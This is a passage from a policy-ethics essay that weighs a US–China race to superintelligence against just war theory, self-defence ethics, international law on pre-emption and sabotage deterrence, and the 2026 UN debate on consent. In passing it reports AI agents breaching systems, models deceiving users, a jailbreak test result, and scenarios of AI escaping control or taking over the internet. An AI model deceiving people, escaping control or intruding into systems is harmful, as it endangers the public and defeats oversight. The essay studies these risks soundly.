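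Right intention is easiest to judge by what a state does when the danger recedes. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany surrendered. For AI, the equivalent test is whether it would slow down once it had a comfortable lead. Amodei says the purpose of a lead is to use it for safety. Yet in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the world economy relies on American AI, and Chinese companies have hardly any customers outside a small group of autocracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so the United States has not used all of it for safety.

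Just war theorists don't usually demand pure motives. A state may defend itself and also welcome the profits, as long as profit isn't the reason it keeps fighting. A company or government could show that its aim is defensive by announcing in advance how large a lead it needs and promising to use any lead beyond that for safety work. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a different aim, since it sets no limit on the lead needed.

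Success requires staying ahead of China and keeping control of what gets built. The United States has a good chance of staying ahead for a few years because of its chips. But Anthropic calls "race" a misleading word because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. If so, the United States would have to defend its lead through each new generation of AI, which might bring a new risk of losing control. Staying ahead could also cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or against the American project itself, before an American advantage became permanent.

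The chance of keeping control is harder to judge. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *An International Agreement* argues that developers are not on track to solve the control problem in time, partly because they can't reliably stop today's weaker models from cheating or deceiving their users. The incidents of 2026 make it difficult to claim that developers are likely to keep control at the current speed, though they don't settle the question.

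### A danger that is years away

An appeal to supreme emergency, which would set aside the ordinary just war conditions, requires a danger that is close as well as grave. Some defenders of racing may make this appeal because they feel that freedom everywhere is at stake. Britain could make it in 1940, but the United States in 2026 is ahead of its rival, and the scenario Anthropic fears is set in 2028.

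The best answer is that even if the danger is distant, the chance to prevent it is now. If the first country to automate AI research pulls away from everyone else, it will be too late to act by the time its dominance is obvious. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it calls 2026 a possible "breakaway opportunity". The argument has some force, since it would be foolish to wait until an enemy is unbeatable before responding.

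But a closing window justifies only the measures needed to keep it open. Tighter export controls would do that without exposing Brazilians to more misalignment risk. The argument from urgency also applies to misalignment, because it will be too late to make a system safe once it has escaped control. Amodei estimates that AI agents might become able to take over the internet between March and September 2027. That would be far less terrible than extinction or a world dictatorship, but it could come sooner than the Chinese challenge Anthropic describes. If urgency excuses extreme measures, it could excuse stopping American AI as easily as speeding it up.

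### Proportionality for a citizen and an outsider

Even if racing met every other condition, the harm it prevents would have to outweigh the harm it risks, and that depends on whose harm a state counts. The following figures are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose that, compared with going more slowly, racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe and removes 30 points from the chance of rival dominance. Call the catastrophe 1 unit of harm, and let *d* be how bad dominance would be for a particular person on the same scale. Racing benefits that person only if

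30 × *d* > 5,

which means that dominance must be more than one sixth as bad for them as catastrophe.

An American who expects to lose a great deal under Chinese dominance might put *d* at 0.3. A farmer in a country that already has an authoritarian government and has little to do with either power might put it at 0.05. The table shows the result for each in hundredths of a unit, first with 5 points of added risk and then with 1.

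| Person | *d* | Harm avoided | Net result if racing adds 5 points | Net result if racing adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen | 0.3 | 9 | +4 | +8 |
| Outsider | 0.05 | 1.5 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

At 5 points of misalignment risk, the citizen should accept the race and the outsider should refuse it. At 1 point both should accept, because the break-even value of *d* has fallen from one sixth to one thirtieth. The outsider objected to the amount of danger, which the United States can reduce by building more carefully. For someone who wants America to lead, this is the best argument for pacing, because every point of risk the country removes makes its lead easier to justify to the rest of the world.

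Outsiders won't all agree. Someone in Taiwan might put *d* higher than most Americans would and accept the 5 points. Many people in China might refuse even 1 point, since an American lead would probably not free them from their own government. Someone who weighed the two dangers as Compton seems to have, with extinction about 33,000 times as bad as tyranny, would accept an added risk of only about nine in a million for the same 30 points.

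The example also shows why last resort matters to proportionality. The 30 points came from comparing racing with going more slowly and doing nothing else. If going more slowly with strict export controls would remove 20 of those points, racing would remove only another 10, while still adding 5 points of catastrophe risk. The break-even value of *d* would then rise to one half, and even the American citizen, at 0.3, should reject racing. A government that compares racing only with slowing down and doing nothing else will therefore make racing look better than it is, even to its own people.

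This calculation leaves out the medicines and growth that AI may bring, which might arrive sooner in a race. It also measures only whether racing benefits someone, and even the outsider who comes out 0.005 ahead has not agreed to the risk.

### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

Advocates can deny the example's assumption that racing increases the risk of catastrophe. In September Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If China would build superintelligence anyway and take less care over it, an American lead might make everyone safer, including the farmer who has no fear of Chinese rule. This would be a much better defence than an appeal to American security, because the lead would also protect outsiders from the danger they object to.

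The American case depends on several claims. The first is that China's AI would advance at about the same speed whatever the United States did. Anthropic's own evidence casts some doubt on this. Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close behind by copying American models, using them in their own research, and obtaining American chips. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and China would probably slow down too, but not stop.

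A second claim is that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are worrying, but the test measured whether a model helps criminals, not whether it escapes control. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents, which shows that American companies are not yet careful enough. It doesn't show that Chinese companies are safer, since the reason may be that American agents are more capable and American companies disclose more.

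Leading must also change what the rival does. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a hurried American project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, a careful one carries 1%, and the Chinese project carries 10%. If the two countries' risks are independent and China builds its system in either case, the total risk is 14.5% when the Americans hurry and 10.9% when they take care. Hurrying then lowers the total only if the American lead cuts the Chinese risk to about 6% or less. It might do so if American developers shared their safety methods, or if a well-controlled American system could contain a Chinese one that escaped. Anthropic also believes that a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. But if Chinese developers finish a year later and ignore American advice, the world still faces the full Chinese risk on top of the American one.

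Companies reason in the same way about each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon as saying that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible AI company and so was racing to get there first. Anthropic can point to its outside evaluators as evidence that it is more careful. Still, it is easy for a company to believe it is more careful than its rivals, so that belief shouldn't count for much unless other people can check it.

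### When China argues the same way

On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. Liu wrote that other companies' models would advance anyway if he stopped working, so he had no choice but to join the arms race. He also compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) finds the comparison abhorrent but reports that Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post. Zhang writes that many Chinese researchers are coming to believe that hostility to China is their American counterparts' only motive.

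Liu fears that a few American companies will keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak models. DeepSeek's answer is to give its models away. Outsiders might find that more attractive than Anthropic's plan to make American AI the backbone of the world economy, although anyone can remove the safeguards from a model that is free to download.

The original justification for the Manhattan Project was that the other side must not get there first, and people in both the United States and China now use the same argument for AI. If a state may race whenever it sincerely believes that its rival would be worse, then both may race. If each adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, people in other countries face almost 10. The benefits don't add up in the same way, because each country's progress makes it more likely to dominate the other, which is what the other is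 racing to prevent.

An American can fairly reply that two arguments with the same form may differ in quality. The United States has elections and independent courts, and China's leaders answer to neither. This is a real reason to prefer American leadership, but these institutions protect Americans first, because outsiders can't vote in American elections. Amodei himself worries that democratic governments might turn AI against their own people, and says some safeguards against this are already eroding.

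Evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Americans would distinguish the American argument for someone in Nairobi. The United States could publish its estimates of the risk, let evaluators from other countries into its companies, and commit to slowing down whenever its lead allowed. It could also publicly offer to slow down, under inspection, if China did the same. If China accepted, most of the reason for racing would be gone. If China refused, the United States would have lost very little and would have a much better claim that racing was its last resort.

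## Threats of sabotage and the rights of endangered states

If a state races to superintelligence, the states it endangers might try to stop it by force, for example by attacking its data centres. People normally may not use force to stop someone from doing what she has a right to do, so such an attack would be aggression if the racing state had a right to impose misalignment risk on others. The state's claim to that right is much weaker if the endangered states may rightly attack.

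Occasionally, a state may be justified in racing to build AI and the people it endangers may also be justified in resisting. A pilot in a just war may be justified in bombing an arms factory even though the blast will kill a family next door. The family has done nothing to lose its right to live, and some philosophers think it would be justified in shooting down the plane. A state that could justify racing only as the lesser evil would be in the pilot's position. Because it would be overriding other people's rights, it could hardly complain if they resisted, whereas it could if they had agreed to the race.

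### The prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. They argued that a state has reason to fear a rival's project because the rival might use its superintelligence to dominate everyone else, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless, or might lose control of it and bring disaster on everyone.

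"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. The paper expects states to begin with covert sabotage and, if that fails, escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in stages would give the rival several chances to back down.

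In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that people help bring it about. Assuming the United States leads, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reached ASI alone. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

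Neither the prediction nor the recommendation shows that China would have a right to attack. Even if your neighbour is certain to slash your tyres, and the street would be safer without your car, she has no right to slash them.

### Two arguments that states may use force

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can be justified in sabotaging a rival. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening sabotage in response can be "proportionate and justifiable". They think disruption would clearly be warranted once a huge fleet of AI systems was designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

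Hendrycks and Khoja argue partly that states can't trust a rival with so much power. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. That is probably true, but distrust isn't evidence that the other side intends an attack, and if distrust were enough, it would justify many wars. The danger of losing control is a better ground because it doesn't depend on hostile intentions. As they note, even a state's allies would have reason to be alarmed.

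The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite that danger to justify threats of force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky called for a treaty halting advanced AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want the major powers to announce that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They would prefer monitoring and clear warnings. But if a state went ahead anyway, they think that "saving the human race ought to qualify" as a reason for limited military action, or even for war if that state escalated.

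*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows force only if it is narrowly targeted, comes after diplomacy has failed, and stops once the threat is gone. States enforcing such a treaty would themselves have given up superintelligence, so they would not be attacking a competitor in order to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They concede that a government might be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. Such a government would regard an airstrike as an attack based on a mistaken forecast, and nobody could prove the government wrong beforehand.

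### Detection, miscalculation and war

Most published replies to MAIM express doubt that it would work, and several of these doubts also affect whether force could be justified. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, but AI has none. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, adds that a state can automate its AI research gradually, so no single step seems worth a war.

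MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would make mistakes less likely, but it would also expose people to attack when they had done much less, including some who might be building a data centre to forecast the weather rather than to develop superintelligence.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakenly order sabotage. Or they might miss a real advance, much as DeepSeek surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. If each government thinks the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each also has a reason to attack first.

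Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Their proposal includes inspections, talks about where the limits lie, and gradual steps, which are meant to prevent a panicked attack. This is a reasonable defence of the full proposal, but it doesn't justify a state that attacks before any of those safeguards exist.

Other researchers propose reducing the need for threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the United States resilient, so that it would not have to fear a rival reaching AGI first. A state that could withstand a rival's lead would have a weaker claim that it needed force to avoid being dominated. Resilience would help less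 against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

### Defence against someone who means no harm

A government that races to build AI does not want a catastrophe, but Jeff McMahan's theory of self-defence does not require bad intent. McMahan, who objected to nuclear deterrence partly because of the risk to others, holds that a person is liable to defensive harm if she is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm to someone else, and if harming her is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. She is liable in the sense that harming her would not wrong her.

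McMahan's best-known example is a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, until a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can survive only by blowing up the car with the driver inside. McMahan thinks he may do so, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others, whereas he did nothing to create the danger. It is therefore fairer, on this view, for her to bear the harm from her bad luck.

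If the careful driver is liable, so are the leaders of a race to superintelligence, who have been warned of a far larger risk. Some of them have given numerical estimates of it.

Many philosophers think McMahan is too hard on the driver. Jonathan Quong argues that people become liable when they treat others as lacking rights they actually have, and that a careful driver doesn't do this, because ordinary driving is a reasonable risk for people to impose on each other. This defence would cover an AI race only if racing were also a reasonable risk to impose. Under Hansson's test of a fair exchange of risks, it seems not to be, because the exposure is so one-sided.

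Liability belongs to individuals, though, and an attack would not hit only the leaders. The engineers at a data centre share some responsibility, the cleaners have hardly any, and the people in the nearby town have none. Seth Lazar has raised this problem against McMahan. If slight responsibility is enough to make someone liable, ordinary taxpayers may become legitimate targets, but if liability requires more, many soldiers are not liable either. Sabotage that stops machines without hurting anyone largely avoids the problem, whereas an airstrike that kills a cleaner wrongs him even if it is the lesser evil.

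The pedestrian in McMahan's example acts when the car is already coming at him. A state that attacks an unfinished AI project is more like someone who blows up a parked car because its owner may one day lose control of it. McMahan has argued that preventive wars are hard to justify partly because the soldiers they kill have usually not yet done anything to become liable to attack.

### How low a probability can justify force

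Philosophers have not agreed on a minimum probability. Comparing expected deaths would permit too many strikes. A strike certain to kill 200 people would, on average, save more lives than it took if it cut the chance of human extinction by one in 40 million. By that standard, a state could justify bombing almost any AI laboratory and probably some biology laboratories.

The sum changes once it includes the possibility of war. The table shows the highest chance of nuclear war at which a strike would still save lives on average. The assumed death tolls are five billion for a nuclear war, the estimate by Xia and colleagues, and eight billion for extinction.

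| Chance that the AI project kills everyone | Strike removes a tenth of that risk | Strike removes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 16% |
| 95% | 15.2% | Even certain war |

Someone who accepts Aaronson's 2% estimate of the AI risk should hardly ever approve of bombing a nuclear power's data centres, but someone who shares the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares could approve even if war was sure to follow, provided that the strike ended the danger. MIRI doubts that it would, since a developer can usually repair the damage and resume. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher. If an airstrike on American or Chinese soil carried a one-in-three chance of war, it would be unjustified everywhere in the table except the bottom right-hand corner. Covert sabotage would be less likely to start a war, so it could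 be justified at lower estimates of the AI risk.

Saving lives on average is also too easy a test. Most people think killing an innocent person needs a stronger justification than failing to save one, which would lower every figure in the table. Most of the people who would starve after a nuclear war live in countries that were not involved in the dispute. A state that bombs a data centre to protect them from misaligned AI exposes them to the risk of nuclear war, usually without asking them.

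### Pre-emptive and preventive force in law

The usual legal test for striking first comes from an 1837 raid in which British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. According to the encyclopedia article *Caroline affair*, the two governments discussed the principle in letters during talks that led to an 1842 treaty. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, held that a state must show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Its response must also go no further than the necessity requires.

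Lawyers usually call force anticipatory or pre-emptive when it stops an attack that is about to happen, and preventive when it removes a danger that might develop later, though usage varies. The handbook chapter *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015) says that anticipatory self-defence requires near-certainty about who will attack, when and where, while preventive self-defence does not. Many states and scholars accept anticipatory force, but preventive force has much less support.

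On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq that it feared would produce nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the United Nations Charter. The voting record, *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, shows that all 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour. In the text, *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the Council called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and from threatening them, and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq had responded to the bombing by starting a larger and secret weapons programme.

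The resolution gives only limited support to a state racing to build superintelligence. It recognized every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, in ways consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It also noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections, which the inspectors said were working. Nobody inspects AI projects that way. A state that invited inspectors would have a much better claim to the protection Iraq received than one that kept them out.

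Yudkowsky and Soares cite a more recent precedent, the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. That strike did not resolve the dispute, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. The American government gave self-defence as one of several justifications. D’Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, argues that the threats from Iran were real, but that a threat must also be imminent to justify force in self-defence. In a statement published by Just Security, more than 100 legal experts found no evidence of an imminent threat. By the end of March the war had killed nearly 2,000 people, and Iran had retaliated against countries that were not taking part, such as Kuwait and Qatar.

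Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, defends a looser standard in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He reads the *Caroline* test as a test of necessity in which imminence is only one factor. On his reading, a state may strike if its adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, if the alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and if competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. The state may therefore take its last chance to act before the adversary becomes too strong to stop, even if no attack is imminent.

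This is probably the best legal argument for sabotaging a superintelligence project, but it is a minority view and fits a different danger. Oakley's example is a state that is building weapons and intends to use them, whereas a government that might lose control of its AI intends no attack. Outsiders have a stronger moral complaint about the danger of catastrophe, but the law of self-defence deals with hostile acts. The plea of necessity can't fill this gap because it never excuses aggression.

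In the 2024 *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen similarly judged that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so self-defence would not justify using force against it. The same reasoning applies to Chinese force against American AI. They thought some digital interference might fall short of force and be lawful. But international law also forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide, and a threat meant to make a rival abandon its AI project is plainly coercive.

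It is less clear whether a rival may decide alone to sabotage a project that endangers everyone. If racing breached the no-harm rule, the injured states could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. A racing state that had assessed the risk and consulted its neighbours would be harder to accuse of a breach, and would give them less legal ground for interfering.

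### When both states claim self-defence

Suppose the United States is ahead in AI and China threatens sabotage. Both countries say they are protecting themselves from the other's dominance, the United States by racing and China by threatening sabotage. China also says that sabotage would protect it from an AI catastrophe.

The United States and China each fear being dominated by the other, so that fear can't settle whose actions are justified. If it justifies the United States exposing the whole world to misalignment risk, it presumably also justifies China disabling some computers. But it would then also justify an American strike on the people preparing the sabotage, and a Chinese strike to prevent the American one.

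The risk of catastrophe can break the tie, provided that China isn't creating a similar risk itself. In the earlier illustration, a hurried American project carried a 5% risk and a Chinese project 10%, for a total of 14.5%. If China sabotaged the American project and finished its own, the total would fall to 10%. Outsiders would be somewhat safer, but China could hardly claim to be defending them while running the larger risk. If China had stopped its own project and let inspectors confirm that it had, its complaint would be much the same as Brazil's. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

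The United States could answer the complaint about catastrophe by slowing AI development under inspection. The complaint about dominance would be harder to answer, because a promise the United States makes before it has overwhelming power may not bind it afterwards. Delaney suggests designing the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept that constraint.

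### A state with no means of sabotage

If being endangered gives a state a moral right to defend itself, Kenya has that right as much as China does. But Kenya cannot disable an American or Chinese data centre, and a system of mutual threats gives influence only to states that can carry them out. In Delaney's account of how MAIM could succeed, the United States and China slow down together and share the future between them. Kenyans would then be safer from misalignment, but might still live under the dominance of two powers instead of one.

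A few smaller countries have some leverage without force. The Netherlands is home to the leading maker of advanced chipmaking machines and can refuse to export them. A country that hosts data centres can set conditions for them. Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights law would help a state defend such restrictions against a challenge, and that it obliges states to cooperate against the threat. They also point out that human rights bodies, unlike most international courts, already have the power to hear complaints. That power is weak against the United States and China, the states that matter most, because neither accepts the authority of a human rights court. The United States has accepted a procedure that lets some other states complain to the United Nations committee on civil and political rights, but the committee cannot force it to comply.

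Kenya can also make claims against the states that would use force on its behalf. The 1981 resolution recognized that states, especially developing countries, have a right to develop technology, so a coalition that restricts chips to prevent superintelligence should leave those countries with access to safe and useful AI. A war over a data centre could ruin Kenya's harvests, so Kenya has as strong a claim to be consulted about the airstrike as about the project.

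## The 2026 United Nations debate and the consent of other states

States that are unable to sabotage a data centre can still publicly state their views on the risk. Many had the chance in late September 2026, when national leaders met in New York for the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual session. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

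The Assembly speeches are some of the best evidence of what other governments would say if asked whether the United States or China may build superintelligence, though nobody asked the Assembly to vote on that question.

### What governments said

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the broadest claim. She told the Assembly on 24 September that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). An opportunity to shape the rules is weaker than a veto, because a state can take part, lose the argument and still be bound by the result, but it is much more than most states have had. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief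 Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Finland and Norway had published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), three days before Mottley spoke. Its 22 signatories are leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They want independent evaluators to test the most capable models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

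Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes the supporters as mostly European, but the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The original 20 have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population. Neither the United States nor China signed.

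On 22 September, President Trump rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said of the technology, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). But he promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

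The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), though letting inspectors into DeepSeek would be harder for China than supporting governance in a speech.

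Trump's objection is essentially a claim of sovereignty, that Americans alone decide what American companies build. Australia also relied on sovereignty in 1973, when it told the World Court that it alone could decide whether to expose its people to French fallout. Australia's prime minister signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and on the day of the Council meeting he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Sovereignty can't settle the dispute because it supports both the American claim to decide what to build and the Australian claim to decide what to be exposed to.

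### Outsiders disagree with each other

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow down seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He feared that a few countries or companies would use safety as a reason to keep the technology for themselves. Pakistan also backed a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

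Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, was less patient with the warnings and told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but said it could also transform healthcare, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, however, complained of "a race with no ethical boundaries".

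Governments outside the race are not united against the risk, but it is a stretch to say that the world accepts it. Nigeria alone has nearly half as many people as the 20 countries that first signed the call combined. But Shettima was talking about hospitals and harvests, and a government that wants AI to forecast rainfall has not agreed to a 2% chance of extinction. The signatories did not refuse the risk outright. They asked for tests and an institution, and did not say how much risk they would tolerate after the tests.

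Governments agreed more about who should decide. South Africa said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, Türkiye wanted a UN convention, and India and Pakistan didn't want other countries to control their access to AI. These governments object to being left out, and they could object to a pause that the United States and China arranged between themselves for the same reason. Argentina is an exception, since Milei doesn't want governments to have that kind of control at all.

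### Should everyone affected have a say?

Mottley's claim rests on the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin, who argued for nuclear disarmament without estimating the odds of war, examined the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A democracy can't settle who may vote by voting, because it has to know who may vote before it can vote on anything. Existing borders are a poor way to settle it, since many of them are the result of wars and accidents. Goodin thinks the best reason for letting a group decide together is that its members' interests are interlinked.

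The principle is very demanding. Suppose a rich country votes on whether to send aid abroad and decides not to. If only people actually affected by the decision had a right to vote, the country could say that the would-be recipients were unaffected, since nothing changed for them. Goodin concludes that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, which would give nearly everyone on Earth a vote on nearly everything. Where this is impractical, he suggests limiting what a country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them.

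Critics of the principle think that having an interest in a decision is not the same as having a right to make it. Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. David Miller, a British political theorist, adds that democracy works best among people who trust each other and expect to keep making decisions together, and that these conditions are hard to achieve if each issue has its own electorate.

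The rejected suitor in Nozick's example loses nothing he had a claim to, because the choice of a husband belongs to the woman, but a person killed by an escaped AI system would lose his life, which he did have a claim to. Miller's objection is more serious, because Americans and Chinese don't trust each other much. But there would be no need to assemble a new electorate for every issue, since extinction would affect everyone and the decision is unusually important. The all-affected principle should apply to this decision if it applies to any.

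Some theorists prefer a narrower rule that gives a vote only to people who must obey the resulting law. Under this rule, Kenyans would have no say in a Californian law about training AI models, because it doesn't bind them. The rule is a reasonable account of who should make a country's ordinary laws, but it seems wrong for decisions that could kill foreigners. It would have given no say to the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, who didn't have to obey American law but died or fell ill because of an American nuclear test.

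### One proposal under four voting rules

States can have a say in a decision without approving it. Collective authorization requires a rule for turning many opinions into one answer, and different rules can give different answers. Suppose a proposal would let the United States and China continue towards superintelligence as long as independent inspectors put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. In a hypothetical vote, 90 of the UN's 193 members support it and 103 oppose it, so it fails if each state has one vote. It passes if votes are weighted by population, because the 90 contain 60% of the world's people, assuming everyone in them agrees with their government. It also passes in the Security Council, where ten of the 15 members support it, including all five permanent members.

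| Rule | What approval requires | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All 193 governments | Refused | One government can block everyone else |
| Majority of states | 97 governments | Refused, with 90 | Barbados counts as much as India |
| Majority of people | More than half of humanity | Approved, with 60% | A few huge countries can outvote the rest |
| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Approved, with ten | The states taking the risk have vetoes |

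Requiring unanimity among states has the same fault as Hansson's veto for every individual, though with 193 vetoes instead of eight billion. Its effect also depends on what happens when states fail to agree. If the proposal were to forbid superintelligence, unanimity would protect the two racing states, because either could refuse. The Security Council veto could protect them too. That is roughly the situation today, since a state may build superintelligence unless others manage to stop it. Creating a danger takes more justification than failing to prevent one, so the state that wants to build should have to win approval.

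If each state's vote counts equally, one Barbadian has as much weight as about 5,000 Indians, and the 97 least populous members form a majority of the UN with less than 5% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population instead favors the largest countries, since the seven most populous, including the United States and China, contain just over half of humanity. The European Union addresses both problems by requiring most of its laws to have the support of 55% of its members, representing 65% of its population. The invented proposal meets neither threshold.

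Majorities can also exploit minorities, as when a whole country puts its waste dump next to one village. This is less of a worry with extinction risk, because the people who voted for the risk would die along with those who voted against it. But the gains might go mostly to one side. For example, Americans could vote for a danger they share with Kenyans in return for wealth and security they largely keep for themselves. A double majority would be more convincing if voters could only approve proposals that capped the risk and divided the benefits fairly.

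### Governments that don't speak for their people

The example is based on the assumption that people agree with their governments, but often they don't, or nobody knows whether they do. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, classed 91 countries as autocracies and 88 as democracies in 2024, and put 72% of the world's people in the autocracies. That share is so high partly because V-Dem counts India as an autocracy, although India holds contested national elections. It is hard to see how an unelected president's vote to accept a risk could count as the consent of the people he rules.

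A dictator's refusal on behalf of his people is a little different from his consent. If a stranger tells a driver not to run me over, his objection can be a good one even though I never appointed him, but his permission to run me over would be worthless. A dictator's objection to an AI race might similarly draw attention to a real complaint, even though his approval would authorize nothing. But refusal can also harm his people. It might delay medicines they want or help a rival they fear more than AI, and he has no authority to accept those losses for them either.

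Surveys record people's own views, though most have covered much milder forms of AI than superintelligence. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. In the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the same time and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. Someone could hold that view because of deepfakes or lost jobs without having thought about extinction.

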